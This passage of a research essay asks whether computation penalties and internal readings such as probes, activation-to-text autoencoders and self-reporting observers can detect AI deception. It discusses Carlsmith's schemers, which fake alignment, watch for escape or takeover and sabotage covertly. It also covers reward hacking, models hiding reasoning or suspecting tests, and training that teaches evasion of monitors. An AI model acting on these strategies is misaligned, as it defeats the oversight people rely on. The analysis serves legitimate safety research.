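Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) looks at the same question for models trained in roughly today's way. He uses "schemer" for a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model trained with standard methods on realistic tasks. Carlsmith says a schemer needs extra reasoning to decide that doing well in training serves its goals, to keep checking whether it could escape or take over, and to carry out any sabotage in the meantime without getting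 caught.

The people most worried about schemers tend to think all of this is easy. Carlsmith agrees about the decision but has more doubts about the checking. He compares the schemer to somebody planning a coup in a surveillance state, where the police control much of the information and constantly set traps. A schemer that spends too much effort looking for an opening does worse at its task, and training penalizes it. One that waits too long gives people time to improve their safeguards. Sabotage takes even more effort, because the schemer can no longer act exactly as a loyal model would. But sabotage is optional, so a patient schemer can avoid this extra effort.

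He also attempts a rough estimate. Suppose a network performs 10,000 steps in sequence on each input and needs ten of them to decide to play along with training before it can start on the task. The decision then uses

10 / 10,000 = 0.1%

of its computation. On the other side, schemers may have an advantage in simplicity, because almost any goal can motivate scheming, including very simple ones. Carlsmith guesses that representing a more complicated goal, such as honesty, takes at most a millionth of a large model's parameters, or 0.0001%. He therefore expects the cost in computation to outweigh the gain in simplicity, while conceding that both could disappear in the noise from choices such as when to stop training. The estimate for computation could also be too high. The model might do the scheming in parallel with useful work, or store the conclusion "do well in training" and never derive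 it again.

If the difference is 0.1%, a general penalty on computation is a poor way to exploit it. Suppose an honest model uses 1 unit and a schemer 1.001, and that chance variation between training runs changes the loss by about 0.01. The penalty needs a weight λ of 10 to produce a difference that large. At that weight, halving a model's computation lowers its penalty by 5, so training would favour doing so even if the model became much less capable. A weaker penalty might still have some effect, because a small but consistent pressure can add up over many updates. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of Hubinger's later views, similarly concludes that although deceptive models are slower than genuinely aligned ones, models biased towards using less computation would probably be uncompetitive.

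Carlsmith also makes more targeted suggestions. Developers could make their traps harder to recognise, so that a schemer needs more computation to tell a real opportunity from a test. They could also force models to plan in writing that people can read, which limits how much hidden scheming a model can do.

### How long people take to lie

Psychologists have measured the extra work of lying mainly through reaction times. Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, in *Lying Takes Time* (2017), combined 114 computerised studies covering 3,307 participants. On average, lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truthful answers, though the gap varied with the type of test.

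| Test | Studies reporting times | Average extra time for lies |
|---|---|---|
| Deny recognising a familiar item (Concealed Information Test) | 32 | 49 ms |
| Lie about some questions and answer others truthfully (Differentiation of Deception) | 8 | 106 ms |
| Sort statements about one's own past (autobiographical Implicit Association Test) | 3 | 149 ms |
| Answer the same questions both ways, as instructed (Sheffield Lie Test) | 47 | 180 ms |

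To compare studies, the researchers used a standardised effect size:

d = (average time for lies − average time for truths) ÷ standard deviation of the difference

They found d = 1.26, or 1.05 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish large effects. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a d of 1.05 means that about 85% of people are slower when they lie. The d is this large partly because the formula removes the variation between fast and slow people. Suppose that truthful and deceptive times both have a standard deviation of 150 ms across people and a correlation of 0.88, the average they found for most of the tests. A gap of 115 ms then gives a d of about 1.6, but dividing the same gap by 150 ms would give only 0.8.

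About 84% of the variation in effect sizes reflected real differences between studies. The effect was smaller when experimenters told participants to lie convincingly. In tests of concealed knowledge, the effect was about twice as large for items that mattered to the participant (d = 1.60 versus 0.74). Telling people to answer as fast as possible made no significant difference.

The effect nearly vanished in 17 further studies in which participants were told how the test worked or how to beat it (d = 0.13, not significantly different from zero). But one of the tricks was to slow down when telling the truth, which hides the extra work of lying without reducing it. A penalty on computation would discourage a model from adding needless computation to its honest answers, so this result is less damaging to the proposal than it looks.

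A more serious problem is that participants in most of these experiments lie only when instructed. In the Sheffield test, the colour of a question can indicate whether to answer truthfully, and a participant who has to lie about a yes-or-no question can find the true answer and reverse it. The test therefore prompts people to work out a lie from the truth. It doesn't show how long a lie takes when the liar has prepared it or has never thought about the truth.

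The gap is much smaller in conversation. Two older meta-analyses of interviews found effects of 0.02 and 0.13, neither significant. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* summarises a later one that found a small but reliable effect of 0.18. Suchotzki and colleagues attribute the older results to poor measurement, because researchers often used stopwatches and recorded only a few answers from each person. That is plausible, but the gap may also be smaller because interviews give people time to prepare and let them choose their own lies.

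Evidence is mixed on whether practice makes lying easier. One theory that Suchotzki and colleagues discuss predicts that lying gets easier as people rehearse the lie and harder the more ingrained the truth is, so telling the truth could sometimes take more effort. In three experiments in *Reaction Time of Motor Responses in Two-Stimulus Paradigms Involving Deception and Congruity* (Vendemia, Buzan and Simon-Dack, 2005), people were still slower to lie even when they were prepared to deceive. *Cortical oscillations and event‐related brain potentials during the preparation and execution* (2024) tested 44 people and found that nearly all of them were slower to lie, with no systematic change in the gap over the session. In *When deception becomes easy* (2015), 68 people took an average of 1,577 ms to lie and 1,410 ms to tell the truth. When no cue came before the question, this gap depended on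 how often people lied, but with a cue it was similar for people who lied often and people who lied rarely.

Some experiments found that people lie as quickly as they tell the truth, or more quickly. After a staged theft, the 17 participants in *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow* (2013) gave false answers as quickly as true ones, although the researchers note that their set-up wasn't well suited to measuring reaction times. Mapala, Warmelink and Linkenauger (2017) found that people answered faster on the questions they had to lie about, while a control group that wasn't lying answered all the questions equally quickly. The researchers suggest that the speed-up may be an unconscious reaction, and question how far the usual finding that lying is slower applies outside the laboratory.

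What happens when the liar has fewer resources matters more for penalties on computation. If lying takes more mental effort, giving people a simultaneous second task should slow their lies more than their truthful answers. In *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?*, Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues combined 21 studies with 792 participants. Telling the truth was consistently faster than lying, but they found no evidence that mental load widened the gap. So even where lying takes longer, mental load doesn't necessarily make it harder relative to telling the truth.

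These studies also provide little evidence about whether people choose to lie. A person might take longer over each lie and still lie more often when rushed, because the temptation comes to mind before the reasons against it. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis et al., 2019) describes the earlier results on this choice as mixed. In some experiments, people's intuitive response to temptation was to lie for their own benefit, and in others it was to be honest. These experiments are a closer comparison with training, because a penalty on computation is meant to change whether the model answers honestly. Timing lies that an experimenter ordered can't show whether the penalty would have that effect.

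### Where a wrong answer forms

Language models can lie without the extra computation that lying seems to require. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, withholds correct answers. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and the model answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48%.

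The wrong answers were traced to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer copies information from earlier positions in the text. An attention head scores each earlier position and takes more information from those with higher scores. In Haiku, internal features that respond to harm interacted with features associated with refusal. This lowered the scores for the correct option, so the heads that would normally have picked it out no longer attended to it. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

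A small example shows how little extra computation this can take. Suppose a head scores the correct option at 2 and the wrong one at 0. The standard formula converts scores into shares of attention:

share for the correct option = e² / (e² + e⁰) = 88%

If the refusal feature lowers the first score by 2, each option gets 50%. The head does the same calculation with different numbers, and the model needs no additional layers or tokens. At least in this mechanism, the model doesn't need to invent a story or predict what the user will believe.

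An accuracy of 48% is also close to what guessing would produce, whereas a model that worked out the right answer and then chose the other one would be wrong nearly every time. But the average alone doesn't show whether the model was guessing, because it might reliably answer about half of the questions wrong and the rest right.

The researchers present the work as preliminary, and withholding a dangerous fact is different from lying for gain. But the work is still a counterexample to the idea that a false answer must take more computation than a true one. Unlike the SmartVault's human simulator, a network that has learned when to avoid the correct answer can give a wrong one without modelling anyone.

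### More reasoning and more evidence

Developers can vary how much a reasoning model writes before answering, which gives another way to study the question. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations covering 24 environments to measure how well another model, the monitor, can detect misbehaviour and other properties by reading this reasoning. In some evaluations, the researchers changed the task, for instance by adding a hint, and tested whether the monitor could tell why the model's behaviour had changed. In others, the monitor had to work out which steps a model had taken in a proof, or whether the model had cheated on a programming task.

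The full paper, *Monitoring monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = share of positive cases it identifies × share of negative cases it clears

A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Scores tended to rise as models wrote more reasoning. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that read only the actions and final answers. However, the monitors did poorly on a task about sycophancy.

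These results are about how much a model's reasoning reveals, not how honest its answers are. A model could lie equally often with short and long reasoning but be easier to catch when the reasoning is long. Suppose each paragraph of reasoning has an independent 5% chance of revealing a lie. Ten paragraphs would then reveal it 40% of the time, and 40 paragraphs would reveal it 87% of the time.

In one OpenAI experiment, researchers asked models a follow-up question after they had answered, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This helped a monitor detect misconduct, particularly when the original reasoning was short. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up and not the reasoning behind it. OpenAI concludes that the models weren't forthcoming with the user, even though their reasoning contained more information.

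OpenAI also trained a series of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of about 100, and compared them at similar levels of ability. A smaller model that reasons at length can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it needs more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". The researchers trained each size only once, so the exact trend is uncertain. Still, a developer who minimised total computation would choose the model that is harder to monitor.

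### What length penalties reward

Developers already have an ordinary reason to discourage long reasoning, which is that every token costs time and money. A simple length penalty has the form

reward = grade − λ × number of tokens

In this example, a model can solve a programming task honestly or pass it by hard-coding the expected answers, which the grading doesn't catch. The numbers in the table are hypothetical, and λ is 0.0001.

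| What the model does | Grade | Tokens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task and writes out its reasoning | 1.00 | 3,000 | 0.70 |
| Solves the task with most of the reasoning unwritten | 0.98 | 800 | 0.90 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1.00 | 600 | 0.94 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1.00 | 200 | 0.98 |

Without the penalty, honest work with full reasoning ties for the highest reward. With the penalty, it gets the lowest reward and silent cheating gets the highest. Cheating lets the model skip the work and write less, and staying silent helps because the penalty doesn't count computation inside the layers. The penalty would favour honesty if the lie took more text than the truth, for example if the model invented an account of a week's research when the honest answer was "I didn't do it".

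According to OpenAI, one way reinforcement learning could make models harder to monitor is by limiting the length of their reasoning, which gives them an incentive to reason less. OpenAI didn't measure this effect separately. In two of its largest training runs, monitorability rose at first and then stayed roughly level, so reinforcement learning at that scale didn't noticeably reduce it. OpenAI's results on reasoning effort are only indirect evidence about length penalties, because asking a finished model to reason less is different from training it to reason less.

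Models have since become better at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Length penalties may not be the cause, since larger models do more computation per token, which leaves more room for unwritten reasoning. But length penalties are riskier for models with this ability, because they can write less with little loss in performance.

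Lindsey gives this as a reason to develop monitors that read activations. It also affects which computation a developer should penalise. Carlsmith suggests making models plan in writing, which would restrict unwritten computation but not written computation. A length penalty does the opposite. Developers who want to discourage deception by penalising computation have more reason to penalise internal steps than tokens, although internal steps are much harder to measure.

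### A direct test

Dishonesty most plausibly takes more computation when a model has to invent a lie about something it already knows and defend it under questioning. The case is weak for stock denials and for answers that the model suppresses, and falsely claiming to have done work probably takes less computation than doing it. An experiment could show whether penalizing computation makes training select honest models, but reaction times and monitorability scores cannot.

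Researchers could train many copies of one model on tasks where honest and dishonest answers earn the same grade, so that only a penalty could favor one over the other. The model would have to be able to vary how many internal steps it takes per token. One group of copies would be penalized for internal steps, another for written tokens, and a third for neither. The tasks would cover three kinds of lie: an invented story that has to stay consistent through follow-up questions, a stock denial, and a false claim to have checked something.

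Less computation also makes honest mistakes more common. The researchers would therefore have to measure each model's beliefs separately, as the MASK benchmark does, and count as dishonest only the answers that contradict those beliefs. To identify false claims about completed work, they would need a record of what the model did.

They would also need many training runs, because each run gives only one observation of which kind of model training selects, however many questions the finished model answers. Suppose half of the runs without a penalty produce honest models. If the penalty had no effect, there would be only about a 2% chance of 15 or more honest models from 20 penalised runs, so that result would be fairly strong evidence that the penalty works.

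If dishonesty takes more computation in general, penalizing internal steps should reduce all three kinds of lie. But the evidence so far suggests that the penalty reduces invented stories, has little effect on stock denials and increases false claims of having checked.

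## Are internal readings accurate enough to rely on?

Developers need an accurate detector whether they train on it or hold it back from training, but different mistakes matter in each case. Those who investigate every flagged answer need a detector with few false alarms. More false alarms are tolerable in training, as long as the detector doesn't always miss the same kind of lie.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

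Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks bad examples above good ones. To use the probe as an alarm, a developer must also choose a threshold. The value of an alarm depends on how common the bad behaviour is.

Suppose that a model deceives people in one answer out of 1,000, and a developer scans a million answers, of which 1,000 are deceptive. If the scores of honest and deceptive answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

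share of lies caught = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − false-alarm rate))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest answers that the probe flags.

| AUROC | False-alarm rate | Lies caught | Honest answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 832 | 9,990 | 8% |
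| 0.99 | 0.1% | 579 | 999 | 37% |
| 0.91 | 1% | 334 | 9,990 | 3% |
| 0.91 | 0.1% | 116 | 999 | 10% |

Even when a probe has an AUROC of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 12 of every 13 answers it flags are honest. A higher threshold removes most of the false alarms, but the probe then misses 42% of the lies.

The same probe looks better as a training signal. If the developer subtracts 1 from the reward of each flagged answer, honest answers lose 0.01 on average and deceptive ones lose 0.83. Training therefore still favours honesty, as long as the probe doesn't always miss the same kind of lie.

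### Lies the probe has never seen

A probe is usually tested on held-out examples from the dataset it was trained on. In many datasets, the model lies because researchers told it to. Suppose one number in a model's activations is above zero only when its instructions call for a lie, and another is above zero only when it believes its own statement is false. In the dataset the two always go together, so a probe that uses only the first number gets a perfect AUROC of 1. When the model lies without being told to, the first number stays at zero and the probe does no better than guessing. Real activations rarely separate this cleanly, but the test score can't show which number a probe relies on.

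A reading can correlate with deception, meaning it tends to be higher when the model deceives, without measuring the part of the computation that produces the deception. Such a reading may be good enough for monitoring as long as the correlation holds, but *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that ordinary training can weaken the correlation. Training on the reading is riskier, because it can lower the reading without removing the deception. Researchers can test whether a reading measures the cause by changing the activations it measures and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

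### Monitors for reward hacking

Goodfire built probes for reward hacking, which was far more common in its tests than one answer in 1,000. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) examined three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. The definition seems broad, since Goodfire's description covers reasoning about hidden tests as well as copying a memorised solution when the instructions forbid it.

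At a rate of 50%, the probe from the first row of the table would be right about 99% of the time when it flagged an attempt, so false alarms would not be much of a problem. A monitor that works well against common cheating can therefore be nearly useless against rare deception.

To find the signal, the researchers used simple synthetic examples of code and subtracted one average from another:

direction = average activation when hacking − average activation when not hacking

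They then checked which texts from the internet activated this direction most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests instead of in ordinary use. Another described an AI that converted aerial photographs into maps and hid information in them for its own later use. The direction seems to represent the general idea of gaming a measure. But it also activates when a model only reads about cheating, so these texts don't show that it causes a model to cheat.

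According to Goodfire, the probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch hacks that language models miss when reading the chain of thought. A smaller experiment, *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, found little benefit where the hacks were already visible in the output. The hacks in that experiment were mostly lazy and obvious. Clever hacks, for which a probe would have been most useful, almost never appeared during training, so reinforcement learning had little chance to strengthen them. The two results are compatible because a probe can help only when the text doesn't make clear whether the model is hacking.

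Goodfire used probe scores as rewards in its work on hallucinations. For reward hacking, it proposes less direct uses in training, such as pausing a run while a hack is in progress, or finding and fixing broken environments and impossible tasks before training continues. It is still researching how much these would help.

These uses differ in how much they encourage evasion. If a developer discards the attempts that a probe flags and trains on the rest, training still favours hacks that the probe misses. Fixing the flaw in the environment is safer, because then no model can exploit it, whether or not the probe would have detected the attempt.

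### Turning activations into text

Researchers use a probe to answer one question chosen in advance. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes an activation in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the tool uses three copies of a model. The first is frozen and supplies the activations. The second, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the third, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

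Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure the reconstruction by

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

The reconstruction score is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it makes no errors. The autoencoders score between 0.6 and 0.8.

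But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Before the main training, the researchers taught both copies to work with summaries of the text the model had just read, and this alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. A description can therefore earn a substantial score by reporting the text and leaving out how the model interprets it. The score also gives little weight to small signals. If a plan to mislead the user accounts for 1% of the variance, leaving it out lowers the score by only 0.01.

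Anthropic has used the tool to look for suspicions that Claude doesn't mention. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while programming, the descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested 16% of the time, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on problems from a popular programming benchmark and below 1% in real conversations with users.

Nobody can check these rates directly, because a model's beliefs aren't observable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead tested whether the rates change as expected, and found that they fell when the tests were more realistic. The verbaliser would produce this pattern if it were reading Claude's suspicions. But it is itself a version of Claude, so it could also produce the pattern by recognising from the activation that the text looks like a test and guessing that the model was suspicious.

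The researchers have some causal evidence from a simpler case. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet, the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse instead, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. With a strong enough change, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked about half the time, sometimes with odd results.

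In another case, the researchers could check a description against the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had classed the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language. An internal reading can therefore improve training without becoming part of the loss or the reward.

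The tool also produces false claims. One description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually get the theme right even when the details are wrong. For example, a description of a text about a dynasty might name a king the text doesn't mention. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more often true. Readers can easily catch errors about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

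Anthropic also tested the autoencoder in an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation, which led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated auditor had to identify the motivation without access to the training data. It succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools. This is a clear improvement, but an auditor that misses the motivation in at least 85% of attempts can't show that a model has no hidden motivation.

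The verbaliser currently requires too much compute for most uses as a training signal. It generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens per activation, describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take three million tokens. Anthropic considers this impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

### Training a model to report on itself

Another approach has the model answer questions about its own conduct, without an outside tool to read its activations. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) added a role called the observer to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. The observer runs on the same weights as the assistant that talks to users and can draw on the same activations. It answers questions about the assistant in the third person, and the assistant never sees the observer's answers.

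The researchers first trained the observer on two kinds of example. In one, it sees a user's request and predicts something about the assistant's response. In the other, it explains a response that the assistant gave under a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, without seeing the instruction. Reinforcement learning then taught it to reason about harder questions, including how the assistant's behaviour would change if someone edited the request. For these, the penalty was

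(stated probability − actual frequency)²

where the actual frequency comes from sampling the assistant's responses. If the observer says 90% and the assistant shows the behaviour 60% of the time, the penalty is 0.09. All of these rewards depend on what the assistant does, so this isn't feedback on internal computation in the sense of a probe penalty. Throughout, the researchers also trained the assistant to stay close to its original behaviour.

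The observer was tested on sycophancy, reward hacking, lies told under pressure and other behavior it hadn't been trained on. The table gives each method's average AUROC when it answers without reasoning first.

| Method | What the answer is based on | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | The transcript and the assistant's own computation | 0.907 |
| Honesty training | A reply from an assistant fine-tuned to be honest | 0.864 |
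| External monitor | The transcript, read by a more capable model | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | The assistant's activations, read by a separately trained model | 0.796 |
| Follow-up question | The original assistant's reply | 0.776 |

Reasoning didn't improve the observer's score. Reinforcement learning raised the score with reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as a much larger model that read the transcript and reasoned about it. The researchers suspect that reasoning didn't help largely because of the answer format, since stating a probability in words gives a coarser score than reading it from the model's output.

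To test whether access to the assistant's computation matters, researchers trained two larger models on the same examples. These scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The gap between these scores and the observer's probably overstates the benefit of access, since the external monitor scored 0.828 without this training. The observer may also have just learned to predict the assistant's behaviour very well, in which case it couldn't report a thought that never affects what the assistant does.

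Training the observer also made the assistant easier to monitor by every other method, and the score for follow-up questions rose from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers don't know why. Since training one role changed the other, they worry that a misaligned assistant could compromise the observer. Although the observer was the most accurate method in this comparison, they recommend against using its reports to train the assistant, which might learn to evade them.

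*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* covers only one model, whose transcripts contained no written reasoning, and its test for reward hacking had only 40 examples. It also doesn't test models that researchers have trained to hide an objective.

### Test models that are too easy to read

To test tools that read a model's internal computation, researchers often use model organisms, which are models they have deliberately trained to behave in some unusual way. They know what the tool should find, which they wouldn't with a model that had become deceptive by accident. But the way they train the behaviour into the model may also make it unusually easy to find.

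*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested this with 61 small models and three harmless quirks. Some models believed false facts about baking cakes, some preferred Italian food, and some brought up submarines whenever the subject was military. The researchers instilled each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Differences in how easy a quirk was to find should therefore come mostly from how the model was made.

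An investigator using activation oracles on texts unrelated to the quirk identified it 41.1% of the time on average. The rate fell to 10.8% for models that had learned the quirk in the most realistic way, from altered examples within an ordinary stage of training. The researchers also made 96 more models by distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of another. Among those that learned from trained models, the investigator identified the quirk 16.3% of the time on average.

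One possible explanation is that researchers often instil a quirk by training a model on strange, repetitive texts, which leave their own traces in the activations. A distilled model learns from another model's more natural answers and doesn't pick up those traces. But no simple rule predicted which models would be hard to read. Diluting the training data with an equal amount of unrelated text lowered the oracle's accuracy in two comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of the methods also changed from one quirk to another.

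The tools generally worked best when they could compare the trained model with the model it came from. A developer auditing a new model may have no such reference copy, because the unwanted behaviour could have emerged at any point in training.

These results make it harder to interpret experiments on planted behaviour. The 12% to 15% success rate in Anthropic's auditing game comes from one model, and another model with the same motivation might be much easier or harder to audit. The problem also affects experiments that train on a detector. If a planted lie is unusually easy to read, the detector is more likely to catch every version of it, and training is more likely to produce honesty instead of evasion.

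Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in several ways, including by distillation. Their own models have only about a billion parameters, and the trait they looked for, a fondness for submarines, is one that a model has no reason to conceal. They expect behaviour to be harder to detect if a model acquires it earlier in training, but they haven't tested this.

### What laboratories use

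Developers of the most advanced models already rely on some internal readings, mostly to decide what to examine more closely. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which a probe checks all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's system screens for assistance with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, and Google DeepMind's screens for cyberattacks. Both target people who misuse a model, so neither addresses whether training could teach the model itself to evade the probe.

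OpenAI applies a similar design to its own agents. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews cases, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. According to the forum post *Rogue AI agents*, the probes inspect the model's activity at every token it writes.

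A second stage of review can remove many of a probe's false alarms. In the earlier example, the probe with an AUROC of 0.99 flagged 832 lies and 9,990 honest answers. If a reviewer confirms 90% of those lies and clears 99% of those honest answers, about 749 lies and 100 honest answers remain flagged, so 88% of the final alarms are correct. The reviewer can't recover the 168 lies that the probe missed, which matter most if a model has learned to avoid the probe.

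Researchers at AI labs have been cautious about relying on internal readings for more than this. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where it could measure progress. Two months later, Nanda, who trusted no existing lie detector, wrote in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the safety reports for new models. He considered its role there "experimental and non-load-bearing".

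Anthropic has since come to rely on these tools more. It used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that tools that translate activations into text were becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production. The company also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, whose explanation often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

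But Lindsey says the monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK's AI Security Institute expressed a similar view the day before, writing in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are "poorly understood".
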